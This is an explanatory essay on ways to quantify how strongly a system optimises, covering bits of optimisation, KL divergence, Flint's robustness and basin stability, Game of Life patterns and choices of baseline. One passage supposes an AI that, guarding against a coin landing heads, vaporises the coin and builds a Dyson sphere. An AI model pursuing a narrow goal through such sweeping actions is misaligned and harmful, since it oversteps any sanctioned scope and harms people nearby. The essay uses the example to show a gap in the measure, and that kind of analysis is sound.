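# How to Quantify How Strongly a System Optimises

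## What must be fixed before optimisation can be measured

In AI safety research, optimisation is a process that moves some part of the world towards a small set of outcomes. A chess program moves the board towards positions in which it has won. Builders turn timber and bricks into one particular house. Natural selection produces organisms that are good at reproducing, although no mind directs it. An observer can often predict the outcome much better than the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose opponent can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves.

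These processes differ in strength, and people want to measure the difference largely because they are concerned about AI. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that how much good or harm a machine can do on a global scale depends on how strongly it can push the future towards the outcomes it ranks highly, and that whether people agree to call it "really intelligent" makes no practical difference. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from Dovetail, a research group working on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are), likewise says that powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimise their environment. The page also acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. Dovetail's *Optimization* adds that only some optimisation is dangerous, so a high measurement would not by itself show that a system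 is dangerous.

### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) proposes a definition that covers the builders, the chess program and much simpler things. The definition applies to a whole physical system, including both whatever acts and whatever it acts on. An *optimising system* tends to move from many starting states to a small *target set* of states, despite perturbations along the way. A *perturbation* is a change imposed on the system or its surroundings while it is running. All the starting states from which the system reaches the target set make up its *basin of attraction*.

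Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate, x = 1, and repeatedly moves x a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero where x² = 2. Each step subtracts one thousandth of the function's slope, 4x(x² − 2), from x. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and later estimates approach 1.41421. If a programmer overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates approach 1.41421 as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed their data in this way.

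Flint describes the basin of this system as every number that the computer can store in the variable, but the program's arithmetic gives a smaller one. Starting from −1, the program reaches the negative square root of two. At 0 the slope is zero, so it stops at once with the wrong answer. From 30 the first step overshoots to about −78, and later steps grow without limit. Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has an edge. Even in a program of a few lines, that edge may not be where one expects.

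Many systems are not optimising systems. If someone moves one ball on a billiard table while the others are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement than they otherwise would have, and nothing corrects the difference. Similarly, a satellite that receives a push stays in its new orbit. A tree is an optimising system. Its target set contains many states, since a full-grown tree can have its branches in many different places, but that set is tiny compared with all the ways of arranging the same atoms.

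A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where Flint's essay appeared, objects that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor, and that the clause about perturbations is redundant because a system still inside its basin of attraction will reach the target anyway. The clause is redundant if the description of the state covers everything that might change. In practice an observer tracks only a few quantities, such as a ball's position, and the clause is a reminder to test other changes too, such as a barrier placed across the ball's path. The reviewer's more serious objection is that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent succeed in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

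*Robust Constraint*, a draft essay on the same subject, rejects the definition as too lenient because it includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Dovetail and Flint both accept that consequence. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and places the ball near the weak end, an answer that depends on having a good scale for measuring optimisation.

### Counting improbability in bits

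The oldest scale is Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of how probable each of them would be with no optimisation going on. The second input is the *baseline distribution*, written p. To score an outcome x, one adds up the baseline probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as x, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum:

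bits of optimisation = −log₂ p(outcomes at least as good as x)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates the formula with eight possible outcomes. If they are equally likely and the system achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability of doing at least this well is 2/8, or 1/4, and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the probability, so 20 bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization* (2026) explains the score as how surprising the result would be if no optimisation process were present.

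Yudkowsky called this quantity "optimization power". Dovetail reserves "power" for optimisation per unit of time, as in physics, so *bits of optimisation* is a less ambiguous name.

*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is also measured in bits, but it needs no ranking. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose a marble in a tray with 16 slots, left alone, is equally likely to end up in any of them, so p is 1/16 for each slot. Someone then tilts the tray, and the marble now ends up in one of four slots, each with probability 1/4. Call this distribution q. The KL divergence of q from p is the sum of q × log₂(q/p) over all slots. Each of the four slots contributes 1/4 × log₂ 4, or half a bit, and the other twelve contribute nothing, so the total is 2 bits.

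The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it depends on which one comes first. With p first, the divergence is infinite because the sum includes twelve slots that the marble can no longer reach, where q is zero.

If the four slots are the target set and all rank equally, the bits of optimisation also come to 2. If the marble instead ends up in the four slots that rank lowest, the KL divergence is still 2 bits, because the distribution has shifted just as far, but the bits of optimisation are zero, because every possible outcome is at least as good as the one that occurred. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) therefore uses KL divergence to measure "disturbance", which is how much an action changes things, regardless of the goal.

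### Orderings and utility functions

Yudkowsky's formula uses a *preference ordering*, in which one of any two outcomes ranks higher or the two tie. The ranking must not run in a circle. Yudkowsky gives an example of a circle from evolutionary biology, in which gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The population then keeps changing without moving up any ranking, so there is no optimisation to measure.

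A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome and so also fixes how much better one outcome is than another. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful.

The difference between an ordering and a utility function matters once outcomes depend on chance. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described five states in rising order, A to E, and a system now in C. It can take a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or one with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the five states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected value of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble's expected value rises to 3.0. If E stays at 4 and A is worth −2, it falls to 1.6. The ordering is the same in all three cases, so it can't determine which gamble is better.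 The commenter concluded that agents need utility functions because they choose between gambles, whereas optimisation is only movement up an ordering. Others in the discussion were not persuaded that the two can be separated so clearly.

A measure without utilities ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A formula in the 2023 post included utilities by counting each outcome's advantage over the worst one, but adding a terrible outcome with zero probability to the list changed the score.

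An ordering alone, however, is not enough to measure optimisation. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, points out that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up, but usually not which of two systems is optimising more strongly. That comparison also requires a probability measure or a utility function.

### What the count of bits leaves out

The score in bits depends on the final outcome, the ranking and the baseline, but not on how the system reached the outcome. A commenter under the 2023 post illustrated this with two adjacent buttons that are equally easy to press. One gives the presser the best possible world, and the other gives them a taco. If there are a million equally likely worlds, the best one scores about 20 bits, while a world with a taco that ranks halfway down the list scores 1 bit.

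The gap shrinks if we assume that, without optimisation, someone would press one of the two buttons at random. The best world then has a baseline probability of one half and scores 1 bit. The taco scores 0 because both outcomes are at least as good as the taco. The commenter considered this fix and replied that finding the right baseline then becomes most of the problem.

An earlier comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar case. It compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can achieve it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, though the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for a searcher that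 tries strings at random and learns only whether each one succeeded. It looks easy to people because they see the short program at once.

The reply holds, but it limits what the number can mean. Bits of optimisation measure how small the target is, not the effort or skill used to hit it. In the earlier post, Yudkowsky had suggested that a measure of intelligence should divide the optimisation by the resources used.

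The score also doesn't depend on whether the outcome would survive interference. Flint compares a ball that rolls down a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If nothing interferes, both balls reach the lowest point and get the same score against the same baseline. If a barrier blocks the slope, only the ball with the robot gets past it. Flint uses this kind of robustness to decide whether a system is optimising, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is.

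The researcher Daniel Filan noticed that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser, because it confines water to a small region that the water would otherwise leave. Against a baseline of freely wandering molecules, the capped bottle scores an enormous number of bits. But if one molecule gets outside, nothing in the system tends to return it. In Flint's terms, the target set is as large as the basin, so the capped bottle is not an optimising system.

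Finally, a system can have a tiny score and vast side effects. Another commenter under the October 2008 post imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to power endless checks that the coin is gone. The chance of a result other than heads was already slightly more than one half, so the AI scores slightly less than 1 bit. For anyone interested in danger, this is the most serious omission, because the score leaves out the harm to people living near that star.

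### The inputs

Before measuring, an investigator has to make four choices. For Flint's ball and robot they might be:

- a boundary around the system: the valley, the ball and the robot, but not the land beyond the ridge;
- a target set or an ordering: the ball at the lowest point, or all positions by height;
- a time span: one hour from the moment of release;
- a set of perturbations (shoves of up to a metre, barriers of up to 20 centimetres) or a baseline (the same valley without the robot).

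KL divergence is a partial exception because one can calculate it without a target. However, it then measures only the amount of change, and calling that change optimisation requires some view of where it was heading.

The target should be chosen before the result is known. Suppose 30 coin flips give a random-looking sequence. Anyone who declares afterwards that this exact sequence was the goal can credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation, or odds of about a billion to one. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that a supposed goal shorten the description of what happens. This goal doesn't, because writing it down takes as many digits as writing down the flips.

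The time span affects both whether a system counts as optimising and how much optimisation is measured. Flint notes that any system in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so over a long enough period nothing is an optimising system. One remedy Flint offers is to consider only behaviour up to a stated time. A longer run can also raise the total. A machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 for two, although it is no better at solving them. Investigators comparing machines should therefore give each the same number of puzzles, or divide each machine's total by the number it was given.

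### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary is the hardest of the four choices, and Flint's notion of *duality* explains why. Duality is how clearly one can distinguish the engine of optimisation, which does the optimising, from its object, which is optimised. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. It can cope with many changes to the vase and the room, but a microscopic change inside the robot may stop the optimisation entirely.

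Flint gives the example of a single tree in a closed region 100 metres on each side, which is not a dualistic system, and asks which part is the engine. Natural selection is not the engine, because it explains where the tree came from but does not drive its growth. DNA is a better candidate but still hard to single out, because every cell carries a copy, damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree. Filan's question about the human liver raises the same problem. A person could not earn money without a liver, yet it seems absurd to call the liver an optimiser of income. Flint thinks such questions have no answer in general, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting.

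Only some measures require dividing the system into engine and object. An experimenter can test a tree with perturbations knowing only its outer boundary, by cutting off a branch and waiting to see whether the tree still reaches full size. But a baseline of the world without the engine does require the division. An experimenter can remove the robot and leave the vase, whereas removing the tree removes engine and object together, so the comparison is between a tree and bare soil.

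To measure how strongly a robot optimises, the investigator must decide whether the baseline probabilities already include the robot's effects. *Robust Constraint* lists this choice among the free parameters of Yudkowsky's measure. If the system includes the agent, the probabilities already reflect what the agent does. Suppose that a vase would stand in the right place one time in 16 without the robot and 99 times in 100 with it. The same success by the same robot scores 4 bits against the first baseline and about 0.01 bits against the second.

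Once these choices are explicit, a measurement can answer three questions: how much the system corrects, how much difference it makes to the outcome it aims at, and how far its effect reaches. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the AI that guards against heads. That AI would presumably undo almost any attempt to bring the coin back. It makes less than one bit of difference to the outcome it aims at, yet its effect reaches at least as far as the star.

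## Measuring the range of perturbations a system corrects

Flint proposes measuring an optimising system by its robustness. This means counting the dimensions along which the system can be perturbed without changing where it tends to end up, and measuring how large a perturbation it absorbs along each one. A dimension is any quantity that can vary separately from the others, such as a ball's position or its speed. The system's *corrected range* consists of the kinds and sizes of perturbation after which it still reaches its target set.

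*The ground of optimization* gives the example of a self-driving car crossing a city. The car may still get across if someone moves it to a different place on the road, but not if someone changes the critical code in its computer's memory. Flint doesn't combine such findings into a single score, so comparing two systems requires a further method.

### After a small push

Flint's billiard table and satellite do not correct any perturbations. Later collisions magnify a push to a billiard ball, while a push to the satellite simply persists. These conclusions depend on the target, which for the satellite Flint takes to be its original orbit. A commenter on the essay pointed out that drag gradually brings a satellite down, so it is an optimising system if the target is a pile of wreckage on the ground. Many satellites also carry rockets that hold them in their orbits. The rockets correct the perturbation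 caused by drag if the target is the orbit, and these roles are reversed if the target is the wreckage.

### The ball with and without the robot

The ball in the valley tolerates changes to its position and velocity, but not much else. For example, it stops rolling if someone turns it into a cube. The robot that can get the ball past a barrier could presumably carry the cube as well. Flint therefore says that the system with the robot optimises more strongly, and that many systems lie between the two.

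The robot also brings new weaknesses. A cut wire or a single flipped bit in its memory might disable it, and a flipped sign in one calculation might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Flint acknowledges that there are more microscopic ways to break the system with the robot than without it. The robot adds some perturbations to the range the system can correct and removes others, so "more robust" has a clear meaning only once we decide how much each kind counts.

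Suppose an experimenter tests each system 200 times, with four kinds of perturbation that come up equally often, and gets these results:

| Perturbation | Recoveries, ball alone | Recoveries, ball with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Shove of up to a metre | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Barrier at a random place on the slope | 20 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Cube in place of the ball | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Random fault in the robot's memory | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

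Without the robot, the ball gets past a barrier only when the barrier lands uphill of it. Memory faults can't affect the ball when there is no robot, so the experimenter counts each one as a recovery. In total, the ball recovers in 120 of 200 trials without the robot, a score of 0.60, and in 170 with it, a score of 0.85.

Suppose instead that memory faults make up 70% of the perturbations and the other kinds 10% each. With the same recovery rates, the ball alone scores 0.84 and the ball with the robot 0.70, which reverses their ranking.

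### Running the trials

Physicists use the same kind of score to measure stability. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out a four-step version for computer simulations. An experimenter could adapt it to other systems as follows:

1. Choose the target set, how close counts as reaching it, and how long the system has to get there.
2. List the kinds of perturbation, and give a probability to each kind and size.
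3. Draw perturbations at random from that distribution, and apply each one to a fresh run of the system.
4. Count the recoveries, M, in N trials. The score is s = M/N.

If a system recovers in a fraction s of N trials, the standard error of that score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(s(1 − s)/N). For 170 recoveries in 200 trials, this is √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or 0.025. The true score therefore probably lies between 0.80 and 0.90. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

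The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so two hundred trials give the same precision for a marble as for a network with hundreds of variables. However, Schultz and colleagues note that each trial of a larger system may take longer.

The standard error formula needs care when the score is near 0% or 100%. If the true score is 1%, 200 trials produce about two recoveries, and the standard error is about 70% of the score itself. If the system recovers in all 200 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading because a system that fails 1.5% of the time would still get through 200 trials without a failure about one time in 20. Finding rare failures requires many more trials or a deliberate search for them.

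*Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data* (van Kan, Jegminat and Donges, 2021) discusses how to estimate the score for systems that can't be run again, using a record of past behaviour that includes strong perturbations. It illustrates the method with simple models of the Amazon rainforest and of the ocean circulation driven by differences in temperature and salt. Whether the method works depends partly on the length of the record, the usual time between perturbations and how quickly the system settles down.

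### Basin stability

Physicists call this score *basin stability*. *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* (Menck, Heitzig and colleagues, 2013) introduced it because the usual way of assessing stability considers only very small perturbations. The paper gives the example of a marble on a hilly track, immersed in honey so that momentum can't carry it over the next hump. The curvature at the bottom of a dip shows how fast the marble returns after a tiny push, but not how far away the humps are, which determines the larger pushes it can recover from.

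Their simplified model of the Amazon shows how misleading small perturbations can be. Trees increase rainfall, so a forest can regrow if the share of land it covers, C, is above a critical threshold. Below the threshold it dies out and leaves savanna. Above it, the cover changes at the rate

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC

where r is the growth rate and x the death rate. The forest settles at C = 1 − x/r. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, for example, it settles at 0.8.

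A drier climate raises the threshold. Suppose a disaster leaves the forest with a random cover between 0 and 1. The forest recovers in 80% of cases if the threshold is 0.2, but in only 30% if it is 0.7. In both climates, it recovers from tiny losses at the same rate, r − x, or 0.8, so an investigator who tested only small losses would see no difference between the two forests. How fast a system corrects small errors is therefore poor evidence of the range of errors it can correct.

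Menck and colleagues also simulated networks of 100 linked oscillators, which are units that each repeat a cycle and can synchronise with one another. They made some networks more random than others and started each from 500 random states. The more random networks had lower basin stability, because fewer of the starting states led to synchrony, even though they scored better on the usual measure of how well a network synchronises.

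Menck and colleagues had to draw the random starts from some finite region. Their results did not change qualitatively when they tried other regions, so changing the distribution does not always change a comparison, although it did change the one between the ball and the robot. They also acknowledge that basin stability contains no information about which perturbations will occur, and suggest combining it with a distribution that makes some more likely than others. The 2016 version includes such a distribution.

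Basin stability counts only whether the system eventually returns, so a robot that burns the hillside before getting the ball to the bottom of the valley still gets a full score. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* points out that what happens on the way can matter just as much in real systems.

### The square-root program

The program that computes the square root of two is simple enough to work out its corrected range exactly. With Flint's step size, each step replaces the estimate x with

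x[1 − 0.004(x² − 2)]

The program keeps only x from one step to the next, so overwriting x during a run has the same effect as starting a new run from the new value. The figures below are calculated from the rule and do not appear in Flint's essay.

The square bracket is positive as long as x² is below 252, which means x below 15.87. From any start between 0 and 15.87, the next estimate is positive and no larger than 6.16, and the estimates then approach √2. If an experimenter draws starts uniformly from 0 to 15, the program therefore scores 100%. (A start of exactly 0 fails, but has no chance of coming up in a continuous draw.)

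Above 15.87 the bracket is negative, so the estimate changes sign. At about 22.4, where x² is 502, the bracket is −1 and the estimate alternates between 22.4 and −22.4 forever. If it starts further from zero, its magnitude grows with each jump until the program crashes.

For estimates between 15.87 and 22.4, the result depends on how many times the sign changes. From 20, the next estimate is −11.84, and the program then approaches −√2, which is the wrong answer. From 22, it goes to −20.4, then to 13.5, and ends at +√2.

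By symmetry, if a start x leads to +√2, then −x leads to −√2. Almost every start between −22.4 and 22.4 leads to one or the other, so exactly half of that interval, a total length of 22.4, leads to +√2. The range of starts from −100 to 100 has length 200, so the score is about 11%.

| Starts drawn evenly from | Share that reaches +√2 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 100% |
| 0 to 20 | 79% |
| −10 to 10 | 50% |
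| −100 to 100 | 11% |
| All numbers the computer can store | under 1% |

The last row uses Flint's own basin and assumes the usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers. Stored numbers are not evenly spaced. Nearly half of them are within about a billionth of zero, where the slope is so small that the program stops at once with the wrong answer. About half are beyond ±22.4, where the program diverges.

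All five scores are correct, but "the program is 100% robust" and "the program is 11% robust" are both incomplete without the distribution of perturbations used. Two scores are comparable only if their distributions match. A score is also incomplete without a deadline, because the program can take many steps to correct an error. Close to √2, each step removes just 1.6% of the remaining error. A run that starts from 1 has reached only about 1.29 after 100 steps, so an experimenter who stopped there would record a failure.

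Close to 22.4, the starts that lead to +√2 and −√2 alternate in ever narrower bands. For example, 22.2 leads to −√2 and 22.37 to +√2. In some systems, these bands are so narrow that rounding errors in a simulation can push a run into the wrong basin. Schultz and colleagues tested the effect of rounding on a driven pendulum that has four main long-run motions. When they changed the number of digits in the calculation, some starts led to a different motion, but the share of 1,000 starts that led to each motion mostly stayed within one standard error.

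They then tried a system in which every neighbourhood of one basin also contains parts of the others, and the estimated shares varied by up to 50%. They recommend repeating the calculation with fewer digits and comparing the change in the score with the standard error. If the change is smaller, rounding has no significant effect.

### Robustness in the Game of Life

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Patterns and whatever disturbs them are both made of cells, so an investigator can specify every perturbation exactly.

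*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) formally defines Flint's idea using the game's grid. A *context* is the rest of the board around a pattern. A pattern is robust for a target set, within a set of contexts, if the board reaches the target set from every context in that set. The basin of attraction is the largest such set of contexts.

This definition includes perturbations in the starting board. One might be a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, on course to hit the main pattern later. The experimenter then doesn't have to intervene from outside the system, although one author accepted in the comments that some outside interventions probably can't be represented this way.

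Krakovna and Kumar match Flint's examples with patterns in the Game of Life. A block (a square of four live cells) corresponds to the bottle cap because it only stays in place. A glider corresponds to the satellite because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its path. An eater corresponds to the ball in the valley because it absorbs gliders that approach it in the right way and is then alone on the board again. A hypothetical eater that moved around in search of other patterns would correspond to the ball with the robot.

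This definition excludes a set of contexts after one failure, so it gives no percentage. A pattern counts as a stronger optimiser if it works in a larger set of contexts and reaches a smaller target set. Both conditions are necessary, because any pattern reaches a target set that includes every possible board, whatever the context. Krakovna and Kumar considered several ways to measure the sizes of these sets, including the number of boards in a set and the length of the shortest program that describes it, but had not found one that was clearly right.

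A commenter with detailed knowledge of Game of Life patterns wrote that nearly any change makes a typical pattern disintegrate, and that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a flip of any single cell. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) perturbed many patterns that maintain or reproduce themselves. They found that resilience was rare, though some structural features improved it.

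An unfinished draft on LessWrong describes a way to measure the robustness of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. The experimenter flips one cell, runs the board for 1,000 steps, counts how many gliders have been lost, and repeats this for every cell on the board. A histogram of the losses would show whether the gun fails gradually or all at once. The author expected most flips either to cause no loss or to destroy the gun, but had not run the experiment.

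A block is small enough to measure the same way by hand. Each perturbation flips one of the 16 cells in the 4 × 4 square centred on the block. The block repairs itself in one step if the flip kills one of its own four cells, but it disappears or turns into a different pattern if the flip brings any of the 12 surrounding cells to life. It therefore corrects 4 of the 16 perturbations, a score of 25%.

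On a board of 100 × 100 cells, the score is 99.7%. Flipping any of those 12 cells ruins the block, as does flipping any of 16 cells slightly further away. A live cell anywhere else dies immediately without affecting the block. The block is the same in both tests, and the score is higher only because most flips on the larger board happen in empty space.

Krakovna and Kumar ran into a version of this problem. They first listed the empty board as an optimising system, because a few stray live cells on it die out. They withdrew the example when they realised that every finite pattern would also qualify, since each is robust to stray cells in the empty area around it. A commenter accepted that result and suggested treating patterns too far apart to affect each other as separate systems, each with its own score.

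### Counting dimensions

The block also shows why counting dimensions, the first half of Flint's proposal, is harder than it sounds, since the count can depend on the choice of axes. For example, suppose a marble's target is a mark on the floor of a straight, level gutter. The marble corrects a push across the gutter but not along it. With one axis across the gutter and one along it, the marble is robust in one dimension out of two. If we turn both axes by 45 degrees, a push along either one moves the marble partly along the gutter, so the count falls to zero.

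Counting the independent directions within the set of corrected pushes solves this problem. The gutter has one such direction, whichever way the axes point.

The solution doesn't help when the system's description grows. A commenter under Flint's essay imagined adding idle variables that the system resets to zero after each step. Each new variable enlarges the basin but leaves the target set the same size, so adding enough of them can make any system look like an arbitrarily strong optimiser. The commenter suggested that requiring the simplest description of the system might fix this.

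*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* traces the difficulty to the words "larger" and "smaller". Calling the basin larger than the target set assumes that all states are equally probable. If the target set contains fewer states but is more probable than the basin, a system that moves into it has only done what was likely anyway. Someone must still choose a distribution, but stating it explicitly lets readers see how much of a score comes from perturbations that could never have mattered.

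### Comparing magnitudes

The second half of Flint's proposal is to measure the size of perturbation that a system absorbs, but a one-metre shove, a 20-centimetre barrier and a flipped bit have no common scale. The LessWrong draft considers ranking dimensions by how steeply performance falls as each one changes, but points out that even a particle's position and momentum have different units. It favours putting a probability distribution over the states and looking at the resulting spread of performance.

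Probabilities have no units, and people can estimate them from what they know about the perturbations a system will face. However, an average can hide a serious weakness. If memory faults make up 1% of perturbations and every one disables the robot, the system can still score 0.99. It is safer to report results for each kind of perturbation separately, along with the size at which the system often fails to recover, such as the barrier height that stops the robot half the time.

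Another researcher, comparing Flint's definition with his own, doubted whether perturbations that never happen in practice are relevant to judging an AI system. An investigator could leave them out of the distribution, but the score would then measure only how the system behaves under expected conditions.

### Objects that resist without steering

A boulder on a beach stays where it is after almost any push, so it could get a perfect score without steering anything. Flint gives the same reply as for the bottle cap, that the boulder's target set is no smaller than its basin. *Robust Constraint* instead makes staying in place the basic concept. It tests whether a set of constraints keeps a system inside a target region after a given time, so the system need not move towards it.

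Flint's reply leaves the choice of basin to the investigator. A commenter made this point with a bottle whose cap lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every molecule would eventually end up inside. The bottle is an optimising system if the basin includes the whole room, but if the basin includes only molecules already in the bottle, the one-way cap is no more an optimiser than an ordinary cap.

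An experimenter can tell the two caps apart by counting only perturbations that take the system out of its target set. A molecule moved outside eventually returns through the one-way cap but not through the ordinary one. Under this rule, pushes that fail to move the boulder add nothing to its score.

The experimenter can also compare the share of runs that start in the target set with the share that end there. For the square-root program, suppose the target set is all numbers within 0.01 of √2. If runs start between 0 and 15, about 0.13% of them start in the target set and all of them end there, a 750-fold increase. For the boulder, both shares are 100%. This comparison lets the experimenter treat the smallness of the target set as a matter of degree, without choosing a cutoff.

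A run can start outside the target set and end inside it without the system correcting anything. In 20 of the trials with a barrier, the ball alone reached the bottom because the barrier had landed behind it. To separate such luck from the system's response, an experimenter has to know what would have happened if the system had been unable to react.

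## Choosing the baseline: the world without the system

In the barrier trials, the ball reached the bottom 20 times out of 50 without any robot, so the robot accounts for only some of its 46 successes. Working out how many requires a *baseline*, the counterfactual situation with which an investigator compares the actual one. "Without the robot" sounds like a single situation, but it can mean that:

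- the robot is absent;
- it is present but idle;
- it moves at random;
- everything stays as it was before the robot acted;
- events follow the average course from many starting states.

A frozen response is a narrower baseline because it removes only the system's reaction to the perturbation. The system acts as it would have without the perturbation. The five wider baselines can give very different scores for the same work.

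### The tidying robot

In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, co-author Matt MacDermott proposes measuring a robot that tidies a room. The room ends up either tidy or untidy, and MacDermott assumes that without the robot it would have only a 1/2048 chance of ending up tidy. If the robot tidies it, the score is −log₂(1/2048), or 11 bits.

The score rises if the investigator assigns a lower probability to the same result occurring without the robot, even though the robot does the same work. A probability of 1/4096 would give a score of 12 bits. A probability of zero would give an infinite score, so MacDermott rules out zero probabilities.

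Suppose someone lives in the house and would tidy the room half the time if there were no robot. Against that baseline, the robot scores 1 bit. If the robot were there but switched off, the same person might leave the job for it and tidy only one time in eight, which gives a score of 3 bits. If the baseline is instead a robot moving at random in an otherwise empty house, it might leave the room tidy one time in 64, and the working robot would score 6 bits.

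| Baseline | Chance of a tidy room | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No robot, house empty | 1/2048 | 11 bits |
| No robot, person at home | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Robot switched off in the room, person at home | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Robot moving at random, house empty | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| Room as it was beforehand | 0 | infinite |

Comparing the world with the robot to the world without it shows what difference it makes to have the robot at all, including indirect effects such as the person doing less housework. Comparing an active robot with an idle one isolates what the robot does, because its bulk and its influence on people's expectations are the same in both situations. A commenter in the same discussion favoured comparing with the outcome of doing nothing, because turning $1,000 into $1 million seems to deserve more credit than having $1 million and leaving it alone.

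A baseline of random movement keeps the hardware the same and tests how much the result depends on using it well. In an empty house, random movement raises the chance of a tidy room from 1/2048 to 1/64, a gain of 5 bits. The remaining 6 bits come from making the right movements. This split depends on what "random" means. Random currents in the motors would tidy a room far less often than random choices from a list of actions such as "pick up a cup" and "close a drawer".

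The earlier state of the room is the easiest baseline to obtain, since it takes only a photograph. But it is a single state without probabilities, so it works only with measures of how far the room has changed. Using it also means attributing to the robot everything that happened in the meantime, including any tidying the person did.

### The average course from many starting states

Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, has a formula that doesn't require anyone to remove or disable anything. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* uses the name "absolute optimisation", written Ω(x), for the number of bits that a state x scores against a chosen distribution. If a system starts in x and reaches the state f_t(x) after a time t, its gain is Ω(f_t(x)) − Ω(x). Altair's *counterfactual optimisation* subtracts the average gain from a set X of starting states:

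Ω_cf(x, t) = [Ω(f_t(x)) − Ω(x)] − average gain over X

The subtraction is useful because some systems move up or down the ordering by default. A ball released on a slope nearly always rolls down and never up, so reaching a lower point is unremarkable. The formula shows whether a particular run did better than usual.

The result depends heavily on X, which Altair suggests could be all possible starting states or a statistical sample. Suppose X contains 100 starting states, each with an untidy room at 0 bits. One of them contains the robot, which tidies the room and gains 11 bits. Ignoring the tiny chance that another room becomes tidy, the average gain is 0.11 bits, so the run with the robot scores 11 − 0.11 = 10.89 bits. If 50 of the starting states contain a robot, each of those runs scores 5.5 bits. If all 100 do, every run scores zero, even though every room ends up tidy.

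The scores over X always average zero, because each is a gain minus the average gain. The formula can therefore identify an unusual run, but it can't measure how strongly the runs optimise as a group. To measure how strongly the robot optimises, we would need X to consist mostly of rooms without a robot, which amounts to removing it after all.

### Two robots and a Go player

Removal has a different weakness when something else would do the job. Suppose there are two robots, either of which would tidy the room alone. If an investigator removes either one, the other tidies the room, so each robot scores close to 0 bits. Someone who tested them only one at a time would conclude that neither makes any difference, but removing both returns the chance of a tidy room to 1/2048 and gives a score of 11 bits.

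The opposite error occurs if the job needs both robots, for example because one lifts and the other sorts. Removing either robot then leaves the room untidy, so each scores 11 bits. These scores add up to 22 bits, but when the investigator removes both robots together, their combined work scores only 11.

The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result in game theory, averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could join. It gives each robot 5.5 bits whether the robots are interchangeable or both essential. The shares add up to the correct total, but you can't tell from them what would happen if you switched off one robot. To keep that information, report the effect of removing each robot separately as well as the effect of removing both.

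Daniel Filan gives a human example in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He is playing the board game Go, thinking hard about each move and playing well. Filan doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan starts to play badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so a test based on removal would not count him as optimising for a win.

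A commenter replied that if Filan wanted his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin would be a mistake. If Filan wanted to win by himself, or to have fun, removing him would defeat that goal. But the commenter acknowledged that it is hard to account for a player who doesn't know Shin is there. Making Filan idle or having him move at random doesn't help, because Shin would still step in. The investigator has to remove Shin from both situations to see Filan's contribution, and so must know about the backup beforehand.

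### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's earlier examples of the bottle cap and the liver show the opposite problem with using removal as the baseline, since both make a large difference without optimising. He was arguing against any definition on which a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower if the system did not exist or did something random. Both the cap and the liver meet this definition.

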